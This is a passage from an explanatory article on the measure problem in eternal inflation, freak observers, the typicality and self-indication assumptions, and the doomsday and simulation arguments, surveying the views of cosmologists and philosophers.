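Other vacua are harder to check. Freivogel and Lippert turned the condition into a prediction that no de Sitter vacuum lasts longer than exp(10⁴⁰) Hubble times, give or take 20 in the upper exponent. They found that lifetimes in one well-studied class of string vacua stay below about exp(10²²) Hubble times. This limit is short enough to prevent freak brains similar to human ones, which form at a rate of at most exp(−10⁵¹), but not thinking devices that form at the theoretical maximum rate of about exp(−10¹⁶). They stress that they examined only a tiny part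 of the range of string vacua. De Simone and colleagues concluded that the scale-factor cutoff had survived the test so far but that "the situation remains uncertain".

Vilenkin returned to the question in 2021 with two colleagues at Tufts. Olum and colleagues point out that earlier work had left small black holes out of the decay rate. A black hole forms by fluctuation at a rate of about exp(−M/T), like any other object, and the lightest has about the Planck mass, 2×10⁻⁵ g. Every vacuum therefore has a decay rate of at least

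exp(−M_Planck/T).

Within the same vacuum, brains heavier than the Planck mass always form at a lower rate than black holes, and this comparison doesn't require knowing how each vacuum decays. A 1 kg brain has the mass of 50 million of the smallest black holes, so its formation rate is theirs raised to the fifty-millionth power.

A black hole counts as decay because the measure assigns the same amount of space to each drifting particle that reaches the cutoff. Particles that fall into a black hole end at its singularity before reaching the cutoff, so the vacuum loses part of its share. In our vacuum, one such hole forms per horizon volume about every exp(10⁶⁰) Hubble times and removes less than 10⁻¹⁸⁰ of that volume. Even a loss this slow eventually matters, because the cutoff goes to infinity. Counting black holes as decay wouldn't help with Page's comoving volume, or with the pocket-based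 measure before Vilenkin's subtraction, because black holes remove space far more slowly than expansion adds it.

The argument depends on several assumptions. Human brains and all computers built so far are heavier than the Planck mass, but nobody knows the minimum mass of a working computer. If storage capacity were the only limit, a freak observer could be lighter than the Planck mass. The argument also requires that the dominant vacuum be unable to host freak observers.

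The formation rate is also in dispute. Physicists calculate such rates from instantons, which are solutions of the equations in imaginary time. The instanton for an uncharged black hole has a sharp point. If solutions with sharp points don't count, only black holes as large as the horizon can form. Olum and colleagues reply that smooth solutions exist for small charged black holes, and that a cloud of dust could form at the same rate and collapse into a black hole.

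They add a more speculative process, in which a small patch of high-energy vacuum forms and inflates on the inside while its outside collapses into a black hole. This would also count as decay and would spread probability more evenly among the vacua. They call their formula for its rate "a plausible guess". No known smooth instanton describes the process, and a proper calculation would need a quantum theory of gravity.

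### Why Vilenkin's group set the pocket-based measure aside

Olum and colleagues also list the pocket-based measure among those that observation has excluded. Their objection concerns Q, the amplitude of the density fluctuations from which galaxies grew, rather than freak observers. Q is about 10⁻⁵ in our universe.

The pocket-based measure favours pockets that inflate for longer, so one that inflates for a billion e-foldings gets at least exp(10⁹) times the weight of one that inflates for 60. In many families of inflation models, the length of inflation either rises or falls steadily as Q increases, so the measure favours whichever extreme value of Q corresponds to the longest inflation.

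The need for galaxies doesn't prevent this, because rare fluctuations would produce a few observers even at a value of Q unsuited to life, and the exponential weight would make them the majority. Most observers would therefore be nearly alone in their surroundings, whereas we see galaxies everywhere and a value of Q well inside the range that suits life.

Feldstein, Hall and Watari raised the "Q catastrophe" in 2005. Vilenkin knew of it before he wrote about freak observers, since he and Garriga used the phrase in a paper's title that same year. The problem may not be fatal, because Bousso and Freivogel allow that it could come from too naive a choice of inflation models. Linde and colleagues, whose stationary measure has the same weakness, say that nobody yet knows whether the problem is real.

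The scale-factor cutoff avoids it altogether because two factors cancel. One extra e-folding of inflation gives a pocket twenty times the volume, but to produce observers before the cutoff, the pocket must form one unit of time earlier, when there were one-twentieth as many pockets.

In 2007 Bousso and colleagues wrote that a refinement of the measure, evidently Vilenkin's repair, "seems ad hoc". They also objected that the measure is well defined only if bubbles have thin walls and never collide, two approximations that cannot both be good at once.

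### Remaining paradoxes and the lack of agreement

The surviving cutoffs also have a problem, which Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin described in 2011. Suppose you toss a fair coin and then go to sleep, for a moment if it lands heads and for one full unit of scale-factor time if it lands tails. The odds are even when you fall asleep. But the number of people doing this grows twentyfold during the long sleep, so at any cutoff only about one in twenty of the long sleepers has woken up. Among those who have woken, about 95% tossed heads, however late the cutoff. You should apparently become 95% sure of heads on waking, although you have learned nothing about the coin.

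Bousso, Freivogel and two colleagues gave one response the same year in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*. They argued that if the odds are right, the missing sleepers never wake up, and the cutoff is a real event that people can encounter. The stationary measure gives the expected odds within one type of pocket, because it resets the clock for each result. Olum asked in the title of a 2012 paper whether eternal inflation has any coherent measure.

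Freivogel thought in 2011 that only two or three distinct proposals were left and that new results could easily exclude them all. Ten years later, Olum and colleagues considered the scale-factor cutoff and a few measures with very similar predictions still viable, but they knew of no principle that would show which is correct. They also mention conjectures in string theory that long-lived de Sitter vacua do not exist. If true, these would rule out many models of eternal inflation. In an introduction for artists dated June 2026, Janssen names no accepted solution.

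## The assumption that we are typical, and its use in doomsday and simulation arguments

When cosmologists reject a measure because of freak observers, they rely on the argument that Bousso and Freivogel used against the pocket-based measure. In general form, it runs:

1. Under the measure, freak observers vastly outnumber ordinary ones.
2. We should reason as if we were a random sample of all observers, so under this measure we should expect to be freaks.
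3. We are not freaks.
4. The measure is therefore wrong.

Vilenkin disputes only the claim about numbers and largely assumes the rest. He writes of "a randomly picked observer" without defending the idea, and addresses whether we are freaks in a parenthesis, "Assuming that we believe we are not." Other physicists have questioned both assumptions.

### Whether we are typical

In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) argue against assuming that we are typical. They imagine two theories about Jupiter, one on which intelligent beings live in its atmosphere and one on which none do. Jupiter is much larger than Earth, so if Jovians exist, they probably far outnumber us, and humans would not be typical of intelligent life in the solar system. Someone who assumes that we are typical would therefore have to conclude, without looking, that there are probably no Jovians, which Hartle and Srednicki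 find absurd.

Hartle and Srednicki trace the mistake to one factor in the calculation. Bayes' rule compares theories by multiplying each one's prior probability (how plausible it was before the data) by its likelihood, the probability it gives to the data. The data here are that H humans exist. Nobody has counted the Jovians, so the likelihood should not depend on how many a theory predicts. Anyone who assumes typicality also multiplies by H/(H + J), where J is the number of Jovians, as though someone had drawn one intelligent being at random and got a human. Hartle and Srednicki call this the "selection fallacy" because no such draw took place. If noticing that one is human were a random draw, each of them could notice it separately, and they could apply the factor twice.

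On their view, a theory passes if it makes it likely that someone, somewhere, has exactly our data. Freaks with jumbled impressions are irrelevant, however many there are. But this test becomes very weak in a large universe, as their own toy model shows. In the model, the universe goes through many cycles, each either red or blue, and each cycle has a probability p of containing observers. We see red. The probability that at least one of n red cycles contains observers is

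1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is 1% and there are 10,000 cycles. One theory makes all of them red and another makes only a tenth of them red. Both give a probability above 99.99% that someone sees red, so our seeing red favours neither theory. Hartle and Srednicki accept this result. In eternal inflation, however, every possible observation occurs infinitely often, so by their standard hardly any observation could distinguish one version of the theory from another.

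Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, recommend the opposite: we should consider ourselves typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence to the contrary. Ideally, the class consists of all observers with exactly the same information. When these observers perform an experiment, they split into groups that see different results, and the probability of each result is the fraction of observers who see it. In practice nobody can specify that much information, so physicists have to use a wider class. Some members of that class will guess wrongly if they assume they are typical, but more will guess correctly, so the assumption "simply improves the odds". Garriga and Vilenkin add that experimenters already do this when they treat a measurement as a random draw from a bell curve of possible errors.

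Defining the class by information also avoids some arbitrary choices. Page once favoured counting all conscious perceptions. Gott objected that he would then have to wonder why he was not one of Earth's 10¹⁵ ants, and he would count only observers who can ask whether they are freaks. Garriga and Vilenkin's ideal class is much narrower, but it includes any freak with our exact memories, which is hard to reconcile with Vilenkin's choice a year earlier to leave freaks out of the count.

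The betting argument works best within a single universe, where the winners and losers all exist. It works less well for choosing between theories, because if there are no Jovians, none can lose the bet.

### What one's own existence is evidence for

Garriga and Vilenkin answer the Jovian objection by changing the priors. For the sake of argument, they adopt the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that one's own existence favours theories with more observers, other things being equal.

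Suppose that Jovians, if they exist, outnumber humans 99 to 1, and that the theories with and without Jovians start out equally likely. The probability of finding oneself human is 1 if there are no Jovians and 1/100 if there are. Typicality alone therefore lowers the probability of the Jovian theory to 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. SIA first raises it to 100/101, or about 99%, because the Jovian theory has a hundred times as many observers. Finding oneself human then divides its odds by a hundred and brings it back to 50%, so we learn nothing about whether Jovians exist from being human, which seems right.

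The same arithmetic applies if we compare a theory that has 99 freaks for every ordinary observer with one that has no freaks. If the freaks' experiences are nothing like ours, they play the same role as the Jovians. Typicality alone reduces the probability of the theory with freaks to 1%, and SIA restores it to 50%. As Carroll (2017) points out in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, the argument for rejecting the theory then fails.

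If all the freaks share our data, every observer under either theory sees what we see. Typicality alone then leaves the probability of the freak-rich theory at 50%, and SIA raises it to 99%. Anyone who accepts SIA should then be 98% sure of being a freak.

In general, typicality alone weights a theory by the fraction of its observers who have our data, while SIA weights it by their number. In a realistic freak-rich theory, some freaks share our data and others don't. If just one of the 99 freaks shares our data, the theory's probability is about 2% under typicality alone and 67% with SIA.

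The best-known objection to SIA is Nick Bostrom's story of the "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to test two theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. Carroll sets SIA aside for this reason.

Rejecting SIA can be just as presumptuous. In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, Gerig (2012) imagines that we find traces of an extinct alien civilization that had either a trillion trillion members or a trillion times as many. A philosopher who counts the aliens in her reference class but rejects SIA must be almost certain that the smaller number is correct, simply because she is human.

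### Whether we could tell that we are freaks

Gott bases the premise that we are not freaks on his ten-second test. In a universe dominated by freaks, almost everyone who shares his memories at the start of the ten seconds would vanish before the end. He compares this to questioning a freak. A freak that has answered 20 questions sensibly will probably fail the 21st, because freaks that last for 21 questions are exponentially rarer than those that last for 20.

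Carroll argues that no such test can work, because almost everyone in such a universe who remembers passing it has just formed with that memory. Other evidence has the same weakness. A person with arms and legs who is sitting in an office is clearly not a bare brain, but the person and the office could have formed together by chance. The radiation entering a telescope could also have formed by chance, even though it looks as if it came from the big bang.

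The argument for rejecting freak-rich theories therefore has a problem whichever reference class it uses. If the class includes freaks with jumbled experiences, we can tell that we are not among them, but Hartle and Srednicki's Jovian objection applies. Restricting the class to observers with exactly our data excludes the Jovians and so avoids that objection, but then we can't tell whether we are freaks.

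Carroll chooses the narrow class. He considers stipulating that we are ordinary observers. Hartle and Srednicki's approach allows this, because it divides a theory into a physical model and a separate rule for how likely we are to be each of the observers in it. Carroll thinks this stipulation "seems like cheating", because it sorts observers by their true origins, which they cannot check.

Carroll's own reason for rejecting these theories is that nobody could have good grounds for believing one. We would have reached such a theory through physics and astronomy, but if it were true, our memories of those subjects would almost certainly have formed by chance, with no connection to the outside world. We would then have no reason to trust the reasoning that led us to the theory. Carroll calls such a theory "cognitively unstable", a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. He concedes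 that it might still be true and that no evidence could noticeably count against it, but he would rule it out before anyone looks at the data by giving it a prior of zero, or very close to zero.

Carroll has replaced a claim about evidence with a claim about which theories deserve consideration, which gives no reason to think that a freak-dominated theory is false. Cosmologists give up less by setting such a theory aside when the problem comes from its measure. No one has independent evidence for any particular measure, so they can discard it and keep the rest of their physics.

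### Induction instead of counting

Two works from 2026 argue that the number of freaks is no reason to reject a cosmological model. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), a machine learning paper, argues in an appendix that freaks are not the source of the problem. Past observations never logically imply anything about future ones. Even in a universe without freaks, someone who considers every possible sequence of future observations equally likely should expect the order they have seen so far to disappear at once.

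Knowing the laws of physics would not help. Someone who knows them but considers every possible state of the universe equally likely in effect believes that the universe is already in equilibrium. Even if they start with a gigabyte of reliable memory, their beliefs can be at most a gigabyte away from equilibrium, far too little to establish that the universe has any large-scale order.

According to Ebtekar and colleagues, a prior that favours order does help. They use universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, with shorter programs getting more. A short program can generate a lifetime of regular observations followed by more of the same, but a program that generates the same lifetime followed by random noise must be much longer. An observer who reasons this way will expect an ordinary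 future even if she knows that the universe is full of freak observers.

The physicist Markus Müller reaches the same conclusion in *Realism about the external world* (2026), a debate with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen. In Müller's theory, a person is a pattern of information that does not belong to any particular body. It makes no sense to ask whether you are the ordinary copy or one of the freak copies, and universal induction alone determines what you are likely to experience next.

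McQueen objects that the pattern may contain information its owner is unaware of. In one of Müller's examples, an insect crawls across the edge of a table. Its nervous system may register the edge, so its state makes a fall predictable even if the insect notices nothing. A freak's state might likewise contain traces of the chaos around it, and induction would then predict that the freak will disintegrate. Müller replies that nearly all freaks form independently of their surroundings and so contain almost no information about them. McQueen and Müller agree that the meaning of the theory's probabilities needs more work.

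The number of freaks is harder to ignore if we don't accept Müller's view of what a person is. Suppose a million freaks share the memories of one ordinary observer, and all of them, including the ordinary observer, bet on an ordinary future. Almost all of them would lose, so induction would be a bad policy by Garriga and Vilenkin's standard, which is whether more people win than lose. Defenders of induction can reply that only induction gives us any reason to believe in the million freaks. Carroll makes a similar point about trusting our own reasoning, but he concludes that we should reject the theory that predicts the freaks, while these defenders reject counting observers as a way to judge induction.

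### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, originated by Brandon Carter and developed by John Leslie, applies typicality to birth order. About 70 billion people have lived so far. Gerig compares two theories that start out equally likely, one in which 10¹¹ people will ever live and another in which 10¹⁶ will. The probability of having any particular birth rank is 1 in 10¹¹ on the smaller total and 1 in 10¹⁶ on the larger. Our rank therefore makes the smaller total 100,000 times more likely than the larger, and on this reasoning humanity will almost certainly die out within a few centuries. SIA cancels this factor exactly, as in the Jovian case, because the larger total includes 100,000 times as many people.

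Vilenkin worked on the doomsday argument before he wrote about freak observers. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue that the argument changes if the universe contains infinitely many civilizations. Long-lived civilizations have more people, so before we consider our birth rank, we are more likely to be in one of them. This cancels the effect of our early rank, so the chance that our civilization will last is the fraction of civilizations that do.

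Our early rank is still evidence about that fraction. If long-lived civilizations were common, almost everyone would live late in one of them. Knobe and colleagues conclude that almost all civilizations die young, which they call "universal doomsday". They infer that we should worry more about dangers that all civilizations share. For example, we should become more confident that solar systems like ours contain many undetected asteroids, but not that any particular asteroid is on course to hit Earth.

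Gerig accepts their conclusion but finds a mistake in their argument. Their formula uses the same symbol for a randomly chosen civilization being short-lived and for our own civilization being short-lived, and the result disappears if the symbol has a single meaning throughout. He repairs the argument by comparing theories about the whole universe, such as one in which all civilizations are short-lived and one in which all are long-lived. He also argues that SIA does not help. If the number of possible people is finite and the universe is large enough to contain them all, everyone will exist under either theory, so our existence favours neither.

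Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, then worked out the odds together. Let f be the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived, and let R be the number of people in a long-lived civilization divided by the number in a short-lived one. The probability that a random observer is born as early as we were is

1 / (1 + f(R − 1)).

If every value of f is equally likely beforehand and R is a million, our chance of long-term survival is roughly 1/ln R, or about 7%. The traditional argument, starting from even odds, gives about one in a million, because it effectively assumes that either all civilizations survive or none do.

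The result depends heavily on the prior. If civilizations face two independent threats instead of one, the chance of survival falls to about 1%. With R at a billion and a prior that allows for many unknown threats, the chance can be as low as four in a million. Gerig and colleagues disagree about the self-indication assumption (SIA), which would cancel the effect.

### The simulation argument

In Bostrom's simulation argument, simulated people could vastly outnumber everyone else if advanced civilizations run many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors. Bostrom then applies a "bland indifference principle", which Birch states as a formula in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*. If you know that a fraction x of observers with experiences like yours are simulated, your confidence that you are simulated should also be x.

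Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilization reaches the necessary level of technology, almost none of those that reach it run such simulations, or we are almost certainly simulated. Thomas emphasizes in *Simulation expectation* that Bostrom does not conclude that we are simulated.

Crawford (2013), in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, objects to the simulation argument because a similarly structured argument leads to the conflicting conclusion that he is a freak observer. Anyone who accepts the simulation argument therefore needs a reason to count simulated minds but not freak observers. Thomas avoids the problem by not counting freak observers as people, but leaves open whether he is most likely one himself.

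Lewis (2013), in *The doomsday argument and the simulation argument*, says that both arguments draw a counterintuitive conclusion from thinking about one's place among a set of possibilities. The freak-observer argument does the same, and it too depends on the choice of reference class. But in eternal inflation it also needs a measure, because there are infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many freak ones. The original doomsday argument compares finite totals, and the simulation argument needs only the fraction of observers who are simulated, which is well defined if the number of observers is finite.

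Universal doomsday involves infinitely many civilizations, so Knobe and colleagues calculate the fraction that are short-lived by counting civilizations inside a sphere and letting the sphere grow without limit. This gives a definite answer within one pocket universe, but comparing different pockets would bring back the measure problem.

People also respond to the three arguments differently. Cosmologists usually reject a theory that would make them freak observers, whereas people who accept the doomsday argument also accept that humanity probably has a short future. This difference is reasonable, because being a freak observer would undermine all our evidence for the cosmology, while a short future would not cast doubt on the population figures behind the doomsday argument. The simulation argument is less clear-cut, because if we are simulated, everything we know about computers comes from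 inside the simulation, and a believer has to explain why that knowledge is still reliable.
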